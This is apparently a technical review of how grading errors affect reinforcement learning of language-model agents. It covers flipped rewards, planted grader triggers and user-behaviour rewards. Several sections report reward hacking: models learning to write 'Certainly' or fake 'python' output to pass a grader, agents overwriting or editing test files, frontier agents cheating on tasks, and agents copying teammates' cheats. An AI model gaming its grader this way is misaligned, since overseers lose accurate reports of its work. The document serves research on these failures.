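| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

Learning changes direction when J crosses zero, as the equation predicts. Above zero, the gain after a fixed amount of training is roughly proportional to J. At J = 0.7, the model made 73% of the gain it made with accurate scores. The collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than such a small negative value would suggest. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, it may have written longer answers that ran past the length limit. The software scored those as zero, which would have added false negatives and pushed J down further.

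At J = 0.3, false positives harm learning more than false negatives. One possible explanation is the standard deviation. At a success rate of 12.8%, the formula gives an advantage gap of 1.56 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone. The real difference would be smaller, because with a 70% false-negative rate about 73% of groups of eight contain no recorded success and produce no update. Rad and colleagues instead cite their late-training result, but that result implies the opposite order, since failures disappear faster when there are no false negatives. The finding also comes from one small model that still failed most of its problems, and the theory suggests that false negatives would do more harm than false positives when an agent already solves most of its tasks.

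### How many more rollouts a noisy grader needs

If each rollout carries a signal of size J plus random variation of roughly constant size, averaging over n rollouts leaves the signal at J and shrinks the random variation in proportion to 1/√n. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore proportional to J√n, so n must grow as 1/J² to keep the ratio constant as J falls. Compared with J = 1, this takes about 2 times as many rollouts at J = 0.7 (1/0.49) and about 11 times as many at J = 0.3 (1/0.09).

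If training with an error-free grader takes 65,000 rollouts, about as many as in Du and colleagues' OpenHands SDK run, equally precise updates would take roughly 130,000 rollouts with a grader whose J is 0.7, and roughly 720,000 with one whose J is 0.3. Since each rollout uses tens of thousands of tokens, improving the grader may well be cheaper than running more rollouts.

Rad and colleagues estimate a smaller increase, to about 1/J times as many training steps, or twice as many at J = 0.5. Their equation follows the average update, which assumes groups so large that chance has no effect. Their estimate therefore applies to runs that already have more rollouts than they need for a stable update direction, and 1/J² applies when chance variation limits learning.

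### When genuine successes are rare

A low false-positive rate can still produce many false rewards. Suppose an agent solves a task 5% of the time, and the grader passes 5% of failures and never fails a success. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 50 succeed and get a reward of 1. Of the 950 failures, 47.5 on average also get a 1. About 49% of the rewarded rollouts are therefore failures, even though J is 0.95.

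With groups of eight, 34% of groups contain at least one genuine success. Another 22% contain no genuine success but at least one failure that the grader rewards, so training on these groups reinforces only failures. Learning still moves in the right direction on average, because the grader rewards every success and only one failure in twenty. But the advantage gap is 30% smaller than with accurate scores, compared with the 5% loss we would expect from J alone.

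If the errors are random, the falsely rewarded attempts have little in common beyond being wrong, so much of their effect on the model cancels out. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, training also spreads the remaining failures evenly across the wrong approaches, so none of them becomes dominant. That protection disappears if the grader keeps passing the same kind of wrong attempt.

A 5% false-negative rate on the same task does far less damage. The agent's recorded success rate falls from 5% to 4.75%, and every rewarded rollout is still a real success. False positives therefore matter more on hard tasks. This is relevant to agents because they are often trained on tasks they seldom solve, although screening tasks beforehand, as Du and colleagues did, removes the most extreme cases.

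### Errors that hit a whole group

Grading errors often come in clusters. For example, a broken test affects every rollout on its task. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared clustered and scattered errors on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems with three tests each. They trained on 374 problems with 16 rollouts per problem and evaluated on 90 others with accurate tests. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a penalty of 0.25 for an answer without properly marked code.

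They flipped 10% of test results in four ways. A flip inverted all test results for every rollout in the group, one test's results for every rollout in the group, all test results for one rollout, or one test result for one rollout. The table gives the average reward at the last evaluation.

| Scope of each flip | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
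| One test, whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| One rollout, all its tests | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test, one rollout | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flips that covered the whole group did less damage than scattered ones. Many entries come from only one or two runs, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

When every reward in a group flips, each advantage changes sign but keeps its size. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f times the correct one, so at f = 10% the update keeps 80% of its average strength. Scattered flips change how rollouts rank within a group, and they also affect groups that should produce no update. If all 16 rollouts succeed, flipping the whole group gives 16 equal scores and still no update. If each rollout has a separate 10% chance of a flip, 81% of such groups end up with at least one false failure, and training then pushes the model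 away from correct work. These pushes balance out on average but make the updates more erratic, especially late in training, when many groups consist entirely of successes.

Plesner and colleagues then raised the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs per rate. Averaged over two late evaluations, the reward stayed within one percentage point of its level with accurate scores at every rate they tried up to 20%, and fell by 2.0 points at 30%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than the measured one. At 40%, the best reward in each run fell by 8.3 points on average.

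At that rate, pass@1 peaked at 75.6%, compared with 81.4% without flips, while pass@16 was the same. The model trained with noisy rewards could solve as many problems in 16 tries, but was less likely to solve them on the first.

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with 40% of the rewards flipped. The model's accuracy rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when the rewards were accurate. According to Gupta and Joshi, the flips applied to whole questions. The training method was PPO, an older relative of GRPO that compares each score with a learned estimate instead of a group mean. At 50% flips, where J is zero, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B, from another model family, collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

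So a developer can't use J to determine how much noise a particular model can tolerate. Of two models of similar size trained with the same kind of noise, the one with noisier rewards did well and the other did not. The theory describes the average update on one task at a time, and it leaves out how a particular model generalizes from one task to another or responds to unstable updates.

Training that tolerates random reward flips may not tolerate a real judge's errors. Plesner and colleagues replaced the test runs with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best reward of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the judge's scores kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differ in both how often they err and the kinds of errors they make, so the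 experiment can't show which difference mattered.

The same study also can't show whether false positives are worse than false negatives. It varied the two rates separately, but it applied each error to the whole group. A false-negative decision turned every success into a failure, and a false-positive decision turned every failure into a success, so either one alone made all the scores equal and erased the update. Apart from the format penalty, swapping the two rates therefore makes no difference to what the model learns. The only direct evidence that false positives do more harm at equal J is the single comparison by Rad and colleagues.

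### How a delay becomes a permanent loss

Training budgets are limited, so if noise halves the speed of learning and the developer doesn't extend the run, the released agent will be worse than one trained without the noise, even if more training would have let it catch up. Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes through their training problems, when the noisy runs were still behind. They acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether those runs would have caught up.

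Some developers also use a *KL penalty*, which pulls the policy back toward what it was before training. The policy stops changing when this pull balances the push from the reward. A noisier grader gives a weaker push, so the policy settles closer to where it started, and more training doesn't move it further.

The version of their equation that includes the penalty shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an agent solves a task 25% of the time at the start, and accurate scores would raise this to 80% under a given penalty. With the same penalty and equal false-positive and false-negative rates, learning stops at about 69% when J is 0.7 and about 46% when J is 0.3. Lowering the penalty would raise these figures, but the penalty also keeps the success rate from falling to zero when J is below zero.

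These conditions help explain why published results disagree so much. In an experiment by El Mansouri and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi review, flipping rewards at random lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That experiment combined a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty and left out GRPO's usual cap on the size of each update. In a short follow-up run, restoring the cap raised the score under noise by about 6 points. Experiments by Rad and colleagues and by Plesner and colleagues used the cap and no KL penalty, which made their runs more tolerant of noise.

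### When tools fail during agent training

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the one experiment on an agent, reported in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. They used TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency in which an agent searches for flights, hotels and other details, then writes an itinerary that must satisfy the customer's budget and preferences. During training, each tool call had a fixed chance of returning an error message saying the tool was unavailable. They varied this chance from 0% to 10%, then tested the trained agents on 1,000 tasks with working tools.

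The agent was a 3-billion-parameter model that solved 48.2% of the test tasks after training without injected failures. Failure rates of up to 5% changed its performance only slightly. At 10%, learning was slower and more erratic, and the final success rate was clearly lower.

A 5% or 10% chance of failure per call adds up over a long rollout. The demonstrations that Wu and colleagues used to prepare their agents averaged about nine tool calls. With nine calls, 37% of rollouts include at least one failure at the 5% rate and 61% do at the 10% rate, so even at the lower rate the agent coped with failures in more than a third of its rollouts.

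But a failed tool differs from a wrong reward. If a search fails and the agent writes an itinerary without a flight, the itinerary deserves its low score. The score is unfair only as a judgment on the agent's decisions, which may have been sensible. An injected failure resembles a false negative because it can penalize sensible decisions, and it can't make a bad itinerary pass. It also changes what the agent experiences, and an agent that meets many errors may learn to retry or work around them. That would help with unreliable tools but might waste effort with reliable ones.

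The 5% threshold therefore doesn't measure how many wrong scores an agent can tolerate. It suggests that developers should track how often tools fail during training as well as how accurate their graders are, at least for small models. Wu and colleagues tested only one model size on one simulated task.

### Can noise help?

A few models have scored higher when trained with noise. In the runs by Plesner and colleagues, GLM4 9B ended slightly higher with 10% of groups flipped than with accurate scores, and Qwen3 8B reached a best pass@1 of 84.1%, compared with 81.4%. The researchers don't claim that noise improved training, and the evidence wouldn't support that claim. Each pass@1 figure comes from two runs, uses the best checkpoint of each run, and is measured on the same 90 problems.

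*Reward dithering*, the idea behind a method called ReDit, deliberately adds a small random number, with an average of zero, to every score. Unlike a grading error, this noise leaves the expected difference between the scores for a success and a failure unchanged. It is meant to keep the model exploring when a pass-or-fail reward gives it nothing to learn from. Plesner and colleagues illustrate the idea on a two-dimensional mathematical surface with many dips. Without noise, the search stayed near the dip where it started, while some of the noisy searches moved toward the lowest point. They did not test this on a language model.

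If all eight rollouts in a group fail, their dithered scores differ only by the random numbers added. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges these differences to the usual size of an advantage, however small the random numbers were. The update then reinforces some failures and penalizes others at random. In Du and colleagues' OpenHands SDK run, about half of the groups had equal scores, and dithering would have produced random updates from them. Those updates average out to zero. Whether the extra exploration is worth the instability for an agent is an open question.

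*Spurious Rewards*, a study that Gupta and Joshi review, started a dispute in 2025 by reporting that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained with randomly assigned rewards. J is zero for such rewards, so the model should have learned nothing. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition.

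Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- **The cap on updates.** GRPO typically stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than about 20% of its old value. A token that already has a 90% probability can't rise that far, so the cap never stops it, but it does hold back rarer tokens. Random updates could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a code-like style, which on this account gives it more correct answers.
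- **Leaked test problems.** Shown 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It had probably seen the problems before, and any training that brought out these memories would raise its score. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **A strong model.** Others calculate that the effect of the cap is too small to teach a model anything, and they report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. They attribute the gains to the strength of the model before training.

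The studies differ in their prompts, caps and models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. The leak best explains why the gains mostly vanished on newer problems, but it can't explain gains on problems a model has never seen. None of the explanations requires the random rewards to contain information about which answers are correct.

The dispute also weakens the evidence that models tolerate noise. Lv and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B reached more than 70% accuracy when they rewarded only phrases such as "first, I need to" and never checked the answer. Most of the rise from 5% to 72% under flipped rewards may therefore not have required correct grading. If so, the small gap between that result and the one with accurate rewards is weak evidence of how well the model learned from noisy scores. A comparable agent might improve just by learning to finish its tasks in the required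 format. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers run comparisons with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, and that they test more than one family of models. A developer who trains an agent with a grader that may be unreliable can use the same comparisons to check whether the agent learned anything from the grades.

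## What happens when the agent can trigger the error

An agent can learn to produce whatever its grader systematically over-rewards. The undeserved reward makes that behaviour more common, so it earns still more undeserved reward. Training may then stall or leave the agent worse than when it started. The training experiments on this problem used arithmetic, mathematics problems and short programs rather than long agent tasks. The tests on agents measure how often finished models cheat, but not how they learned to cheat.

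### How the feedback works

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which a reward model, a model trained to score outputs, gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures than to comparable outputs that didn't. Models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures. OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune new models, and several models became fixated on creatures.

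A small calculation shows why such a loop is hard to notice early. Suppose a coding agent repairs a fault 25% of the time, and its grader also passes any rollout whose closing message claims that all tests pass. Assume the claim is independent of whether the repair works. If a share f of rollouts contains the claim, the false-positive rate is f, J is 1 − f, and the grader passes q = f + 0.25(1 − f) of all rollouts. In a large group, a rollout with the claim gets an advantage of √((1 − q)/q). The gap in average advantage between genuine successes and failures is J/√(q(1 − q)), as it is for random errors.

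| Rollouts with the claim | Advantage of a rollout with the claim | Advantage gap between success and failure | Groups of eight in which all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1.70 | 2.26 | 0% |
| 10% | +1.44 | 1.92 | 0% |
| 40% | +0.90 | 1.21 | 1% |
| 90% | +0.28 | 0.38 | 54% |
| 99% | +0.09 | 0.12 | 94% |

At the start J is 0.99, and an auditor would rate the grader as excellent. But the claim's advantage is positive until every rollout contains it, so the claim keeps spreading. Once it is in every rollout, the scores within nearly every group are equal, and the agent learns almost nothing more about repairing faults.

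If the rewarded feature also causes failure, its spread directly lowers the agent's true success rate. Suppose rollouts with the feature never succeed and the others still succeed 25% of the time. Once 90% of rollouts have the feature, the true success rate is 2.5%.

This sketch leaves out what the agent learns from its genuine successes in the meantime. Gupta and Joshi found no theory of exploitable errors under GRPO comparable to the one for random errors.

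### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an otherwise accurate grader and studied what two models learned from it. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. A program can check the answers exactly, so the researchers could track the true success rate alongside the faulty score. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems at the sampling setting used in training.

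The table gives pass@1 after training, measured with accurate scores on 500 other problems.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: 20% of wrong answers pass | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random: 50% of wrong answers pass | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: 20% of correct answers fail | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random: 50% of correct answers fail | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers fail if they contain a certain formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
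| Correct answers fail if they lack that mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Wrong answers pass if they are off by less than 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Wrong answers pass if they are off by less than 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Any answer with the word "Certainly" passes | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any answer with the word "python" passes | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors, which served as a control, lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points. OLMo's score fell by 13.5 points when half of its correct answers were marked wrong, a larger loss than the word "delay" in the study's title suggests. The control also gives only mixed support to the idea that false positives are the worse kind of random error. At J = 0.5, false positives hurt Qwen slightly more than false negatives did, but false negatives lowered OLMo's score by 7.4 points more than false positives did. OLMo's result fits the theory, which predicts that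 false negatives hurt more once a model solves most of its problems.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm in most runs, because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme version, the grader failed every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct work. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then got better at arithmetic, but their answers would not have suited a user who wanted plain English.

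Systematic false positives did far more damage. When the grader accepted rough answers, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps and learning stalled. When the trigger was "Certainly", Qwen opened with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. When the trigger was "python", it wrote code it could not run and then made up the output.

When given 16 attempts per problem, the "Certainly" model solved 90.0% of problems and the "python" model solved only 4.0%. The model trained with accurate scores solved 91.0%, so the "Certainly" model could still find almost as many right answers, but it no longer found them reliably.

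The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training methods and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But when Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote "python" during training, and the same flaw in the grader had no effect. Whether an error can be exploited therefore depends on the policy as well as the grader.

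### Which triggers take hold

To find out why one word stalled training and another destroyed the model, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's *conditional advantage*. It is the average advantage, calculated with accurate scores, of the rollouts that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here S_t is the set of rollouts that contain trigger t, and A*_i is the advantage rollout i would get from an accurate grader. A positive conditional advantage means the trigger tends to accompany good work. The researchers then trained about 60 copies of OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger, and compared the results with each phrase's conditional advantage and how often it appeared before training.

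Gupta and Joshi summarize the finding as the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. This makes sense as a measure of early influence because it combines how often the trigger appears with how much each appearance counts.

Suppose a hypothetical coding agent succeeds 25% of the time, and its judge passes any repair that comes with a list of changed files. Such lists appear in 40% of rollouts, of which 29% succeed, so the conditional advantage is about +0.1 and its product with the frequency is 0.04. If the judge instead passes any repair that comes with a new test for the fault, the trigger appears in only 1% of rollouts, but 90% of those succeed. The conditional advantage is then about +1.5 and the product is 0.015. The file list is the weaker trigger, but it has more than twice the initial influence of the new test because it appears 40 times as often.

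That ranking may not last. Even an accurate grader would reward rollouts that include a new test, because most of them succeed. If their share grew from 1% to 10% and their conditional advantage stayed the same, the product of the two would rise to 0.15, well above the product for the file list.

Four of the phrases that Egashira and colleagues tried expose a more serious problem with the product:

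| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | True success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 2% |

The largest product in the table led to a plateau at 68%, while a product half that size with the opposite sign led to collapse. The smallest negative product did no visible harm. So the product can't be used on its own to rank how dangerous the errors are, and Egashira and colleagues discuss frequency and conditional advantage as separate factors.

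A trigger that accompanies success tends to produce a plateau, even if it starts out rare, because training reinforces it along with the correct work. A trigger that accompanies failure is dangerous mainly when it is common from the start. With the more common trigger "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. The rarer "let me verify" faded because training on genuine successes made it less frequent before the undeserved reward could make it more frequent.

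A developer could measure both factors before training, but only for a trigger that somebody has already thought of, and only with a trustworthy way to score the sample. The grader's overall error rate is a poor substitute for these measurements. When Egashira and colleagues accepted wrong answers only above or only below the correct answer, the grader made fewer mistakes than when it accepted both, but the outcome was worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided reward apparently pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

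### Triggers that pay only some of the time

In the main experiments, the grader always rewarded the trigger. Egashira and colleagues also tried graders that rewarded it only 80% or 50% of the time. For the triggers that had caused plateaus, results improved as the trigger was rewarded less often. When "python" was rewarded 80% of the time, training slowed badly but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's true success rate fell at first, as before, then began to recover after about 100 steps, but ended below the level reached with accurate scores. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the trigger at all, and training was only slightly slower than with accurate scores.

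Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to the trigger's conditional advantage being too low. This explanation can't be right as stated, because conditional advantage is calculated with accurate scores and doesn't depend on how often the faulty grader gives a reward.

A simpler explanation is that the results depend on which kind of attempt earns more reward on average. A "python" answer is almost always wrong, so its average reward is set by how often the grader rewards the trigger, and is 1, 0.8 or 0.5. An ordinary attempt earns the model's true success rate, which starts at about 0.2 and can reach about 0.86. If the trigger is always rewarded, ordinary attempts can never earn more. If it is rewarded 80% of the time, they earn more only late in training, and if it is rewarded half the time, they can earn more while the trigger is still rare. This fits all three results, although nobody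 has tested it directly.

If the explanation is right, a partial defence works well on easy tasks but badly on hard ones. An agent that solves a task 70% of the time gains nothing from an exploit that the grader catches half the time. But if the agent solves a task only 5% of the time, an exploit that escapes detection once in ten attempts still yields twice the expected reward of real work.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

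Egashira and colleagues chose the errors in their experiments, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in MBPP, the set of Python problems that Plesner and colleagues also used. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem, and many wrong programs that pass the original three tests fail the added ones.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds. The two sets of runs differed only in whether rewards came from the original tests or the extra tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

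The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. But on held-out problems scored with the extra tests, the model trained on the original tests was only 0.20 points worse. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse, which is within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, also stayed within the margin.

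Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests. About 48% were definitely wrong, while many of the others had failed because of quirks in the extra tests. But the share of false positives didn't grow during training, and the untrained models had already written the same kinds of wrong program. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different, and none showed signs of deliberate cheating.

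The most likely reason is that these errors had no common trigger. Using "Certainly" earned a reward on every sum, so what the model learned from one problem worked on the next. A missing MBPP test lets one specific mistake earn a reward on one problem. For example, a program that mishandles an empty list may pass where no test uses an empty list, but the same mistake may fail on another problem. The undeserved rewards therefore favored mistakes the model was already making, without teaching it a general trick.

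The same reasoning suggests that the most concerning agent errors are those that can work in thousands of repositories, such as reading the fix from the git history or editing the test files, because training can reinforce them as habits. A repair that passes because one project's tests miss a special case is closer to Zhang's false positives. But Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs, and Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer training.

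Errors without a common trigger can still reduce accuracy when there are enough of them. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers to mathematics problems with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The loss grew steadily with the error rate, without the sudden collapse that the "python" trigger caused.

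### Training against a judge

A judge can have weaknesses that a policy can exploit on almost any question, and policies have learned to exploit them without being shown how. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that tended to approve generic opening phrases. Eventually 94% of the model's outputs consisted of one such phrase. In another, Li and colleagues repeated a training run on mathematics problems ten times. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, which became dominant within about 170 steps.

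An empty answer is an ideal trigger because it requires no skill and works on every question. Once it reliably earns a reward, a serious attempt can't earn more and may earn less. The judge's scores stay high throughout, as they did when Plesner and colleagues trained a model with a small judge and the model got worse.

Subtler biases take longer to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that planted eight biases in rubric judges. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, taking longer with those less connected to the task, and never exploited the other two. A short trial run can therefore end before the policy starts to exploit a bias.

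A stronger judge may also miss the exploit. In another study from the survey, policies trained against judges that reasoned before giving a verdict produced outputs that also fooled the "gold" judge the researchers used to measure true quality. A developer who checks one judge with another needs evidence that the same outputs don't fool both.

Huang and colleagues compared three kinds of grader for mathematics answers, and Gupta and Joshi summarize the results. A *rule-based* verifier uses fixed rules to compare the final answer with the reference answer. A *generative* verifier is a language model that writes its verdict, often with reasoning. A *discriminative* verifier is a model that directly outputs a score or class.

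The rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 7% to 14% of correct ones, usually because the answer was written differently. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. Egashira and colleagues, discussing the same work, note that language-model verifiers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers. A developer choosing by accuracy would have picked one of those verifiers.

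The verifiers ranked differently when used in training. The rules' false negatives limited how well the policy could do, but the rules' score remained a usable guide. With a fine-tuned generative verifier, the recorded reward kept rising after about step 450 while the true reward diverged from it. Simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases. Discriminative verifiers resisted these patterns, and the policy didn't learn to exploit the discriminative verifier used in training.

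This doesn't make rules safe in general. In a logic task that Gupta and Joshi describe, a fixed program checked whether the model's rule gave the right label to each example. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The program compared the labels correctly, but it tested for something easier than what the designer wanted.

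### When the agent can change the grader

Coding agents can sometimes edit the files used to grade their work. Two studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey let language models edit such files on short programming tasks, which makes these studies the closest controlled experiments to agent training.

Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by overwriting the tests. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Without the examples, two of eight models discovered the exploit on their own, and their true performance stalled. A few bad examples in the data used before reinforcement learning can thus make an otherwise rare exploit more frequent when reinforcement learning begins.

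In the study by Wu and Tang, models tried to overwrite the grader, failed, and went back to ordinary work. Later they tried again and succeeded, most readily on tasks where genuine rewards were scarce. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, eventually cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. The absence of cheating early in a run is therefore weak evidence that the model won't cheat later.

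Behavior that triggers the error can already be common in agents when training starts. Du and colleagues' coding agents edited the test files at rates of up to 19.4%, while the phrase that destroyed OLMo initially appeared about 13% of the time.

### Does the kind of error matter more than the rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The best support comes from comparisons within one experiment. Qwen's pass@1 fell by 3.4 points when the grader randomly passed half of all wrong answers, and by 85.0 points when it passed every answer containing one initially uncommon word.

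The structure of the errors matters more than their rate, but the rate still matters within each kind of error. When "python" was rewarded 50% of the time instead of 100%, the result was a slight delay rather than a collapse. Overall accuracy also has some predictive value. In one study from the survey, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than at the start, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

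The survey's evidence also comes from a narrow set of models. Of its 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, often alongside others. This reliance on Qwen may exaggerate how readily models exploit graders, since Llama-3.1-8B resisted in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment when Qwen models of similar size did not. But OLMo collapsed and stalled under the same triggers as Qwen, and Phi-4-mini learned to overwrite its grader, so the problem isn't limited to Qwen models.

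The larger gap is that Gupta and Joshi found no training study of agent graders. Developers have seen exploits while training agents, and Cursor has reported some from training on live users, but these reports don't show how the same agent would have turned out with an accurate grader. An agent has many more ways to affect its score than a model that writes one answer, but it also has more chances to be caught, and nobody has measured the net effect.

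### Cheating by finished agents

Tests of released models give some idea of how common cheating already is. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant runs five times.

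iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which is based on TechCrunch's reporting, gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

The rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for Opus 5.5 on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate on the benchmark, but nearly three times Gray Swan's figure. Gray Swan also counts behaviour that has little to do with a grader. For example, Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free up disk space and deleted a file another team was using.

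Both tests show that a developer who starts reinforcement learning from a released model may be starting with a policy that cheats often, though neither shows that reward errors caused the cheating. If the grader in training rewards the same kind of cheating, such a policy will be rewarded for it from the start.

The starting frequency also depends on what an agent has seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on teams of agents, using six frontier models with no further training. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any earlier work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When these agents were given a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents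 that had seen an empty record.

Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Rollouts in training normally run in separate sandboxes, which should prevent such copying. But if files or logs from earlier attempts remain in the sandbox, a single successful exploit could become common before any weight update reinforces it.

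## Learning from the behaviour of live users

A developer can also base the reward on how users react to the agent's work. For example, training reinforces edits that a programmer keeps and discourages edits that the programmer deletes and complains about. Nobody has to write a test or a rubric, and the agent trains on the tasks it faces in use. But people keep edits, delete them and complain for many reasons besides the quality of the work, so their behaviour is an uncertain guide to that quality. The evidence comes from companies' accounts of their own products, experiments with simulated users, and studies of chat logs. Only the experiments compare learning from users' reactions with learning from accurate scores.

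### From behaviour to reward

*Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of its coding agent. The *keep rate* is the share of the agent's changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the other measure, a language model reads the user's next message and judges whether the user was satisfied, which is likely if they move on to the next feature and unlikely if they paste in an error report.

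Heule and Katz use these measures for evaluation, but Cursor's training rewards draw on similar behaviour. Each kind of behaviour has more than one possible cause:

| What the user does | Usual interpretation | What else could cause it | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps an edit | The edit was good | The user never read it, or repaired it because that was easier than starting again | Systematic: favors flaws that are hard to see or cheap to fix |
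| Removes an edit | The edit was bad | The user's plans changed | Random, if the new plan had nothing to do with the edit |
| Accepts a suggestion | The user wanted it | Haste, or correcting it takes less time than typing | Random if the user accepts by reflex, systematic if plausible-looking suggestions benefit most |
| Ignores a suggestion | The user didn't want it | The user was typing too fast to read it | Mostly random |
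| Says thanks or moves on | The user was satisfied | Politeness, giving up, or a failure the user can't see | Systematic: favors hidden failures and pleasant manners |
| Complains or asks again | The user was dissatisfied | The task was hard, or the first request was unclear | Systematic: tied to the task |

An error tied to the task does less damage than one tied to the response. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average update is proportional to

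$$E\big[\,r(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

Here s is the request and its context, a is the agent's response, r is the recorded reward, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives that response. The gradient ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the response more likely. Suppose users take a fixed amount off the reward for a hard request, whatever the agent does. That deduction would push down the probability of every response to the request, but the probabilities must add up to one, so its average effect is zero.

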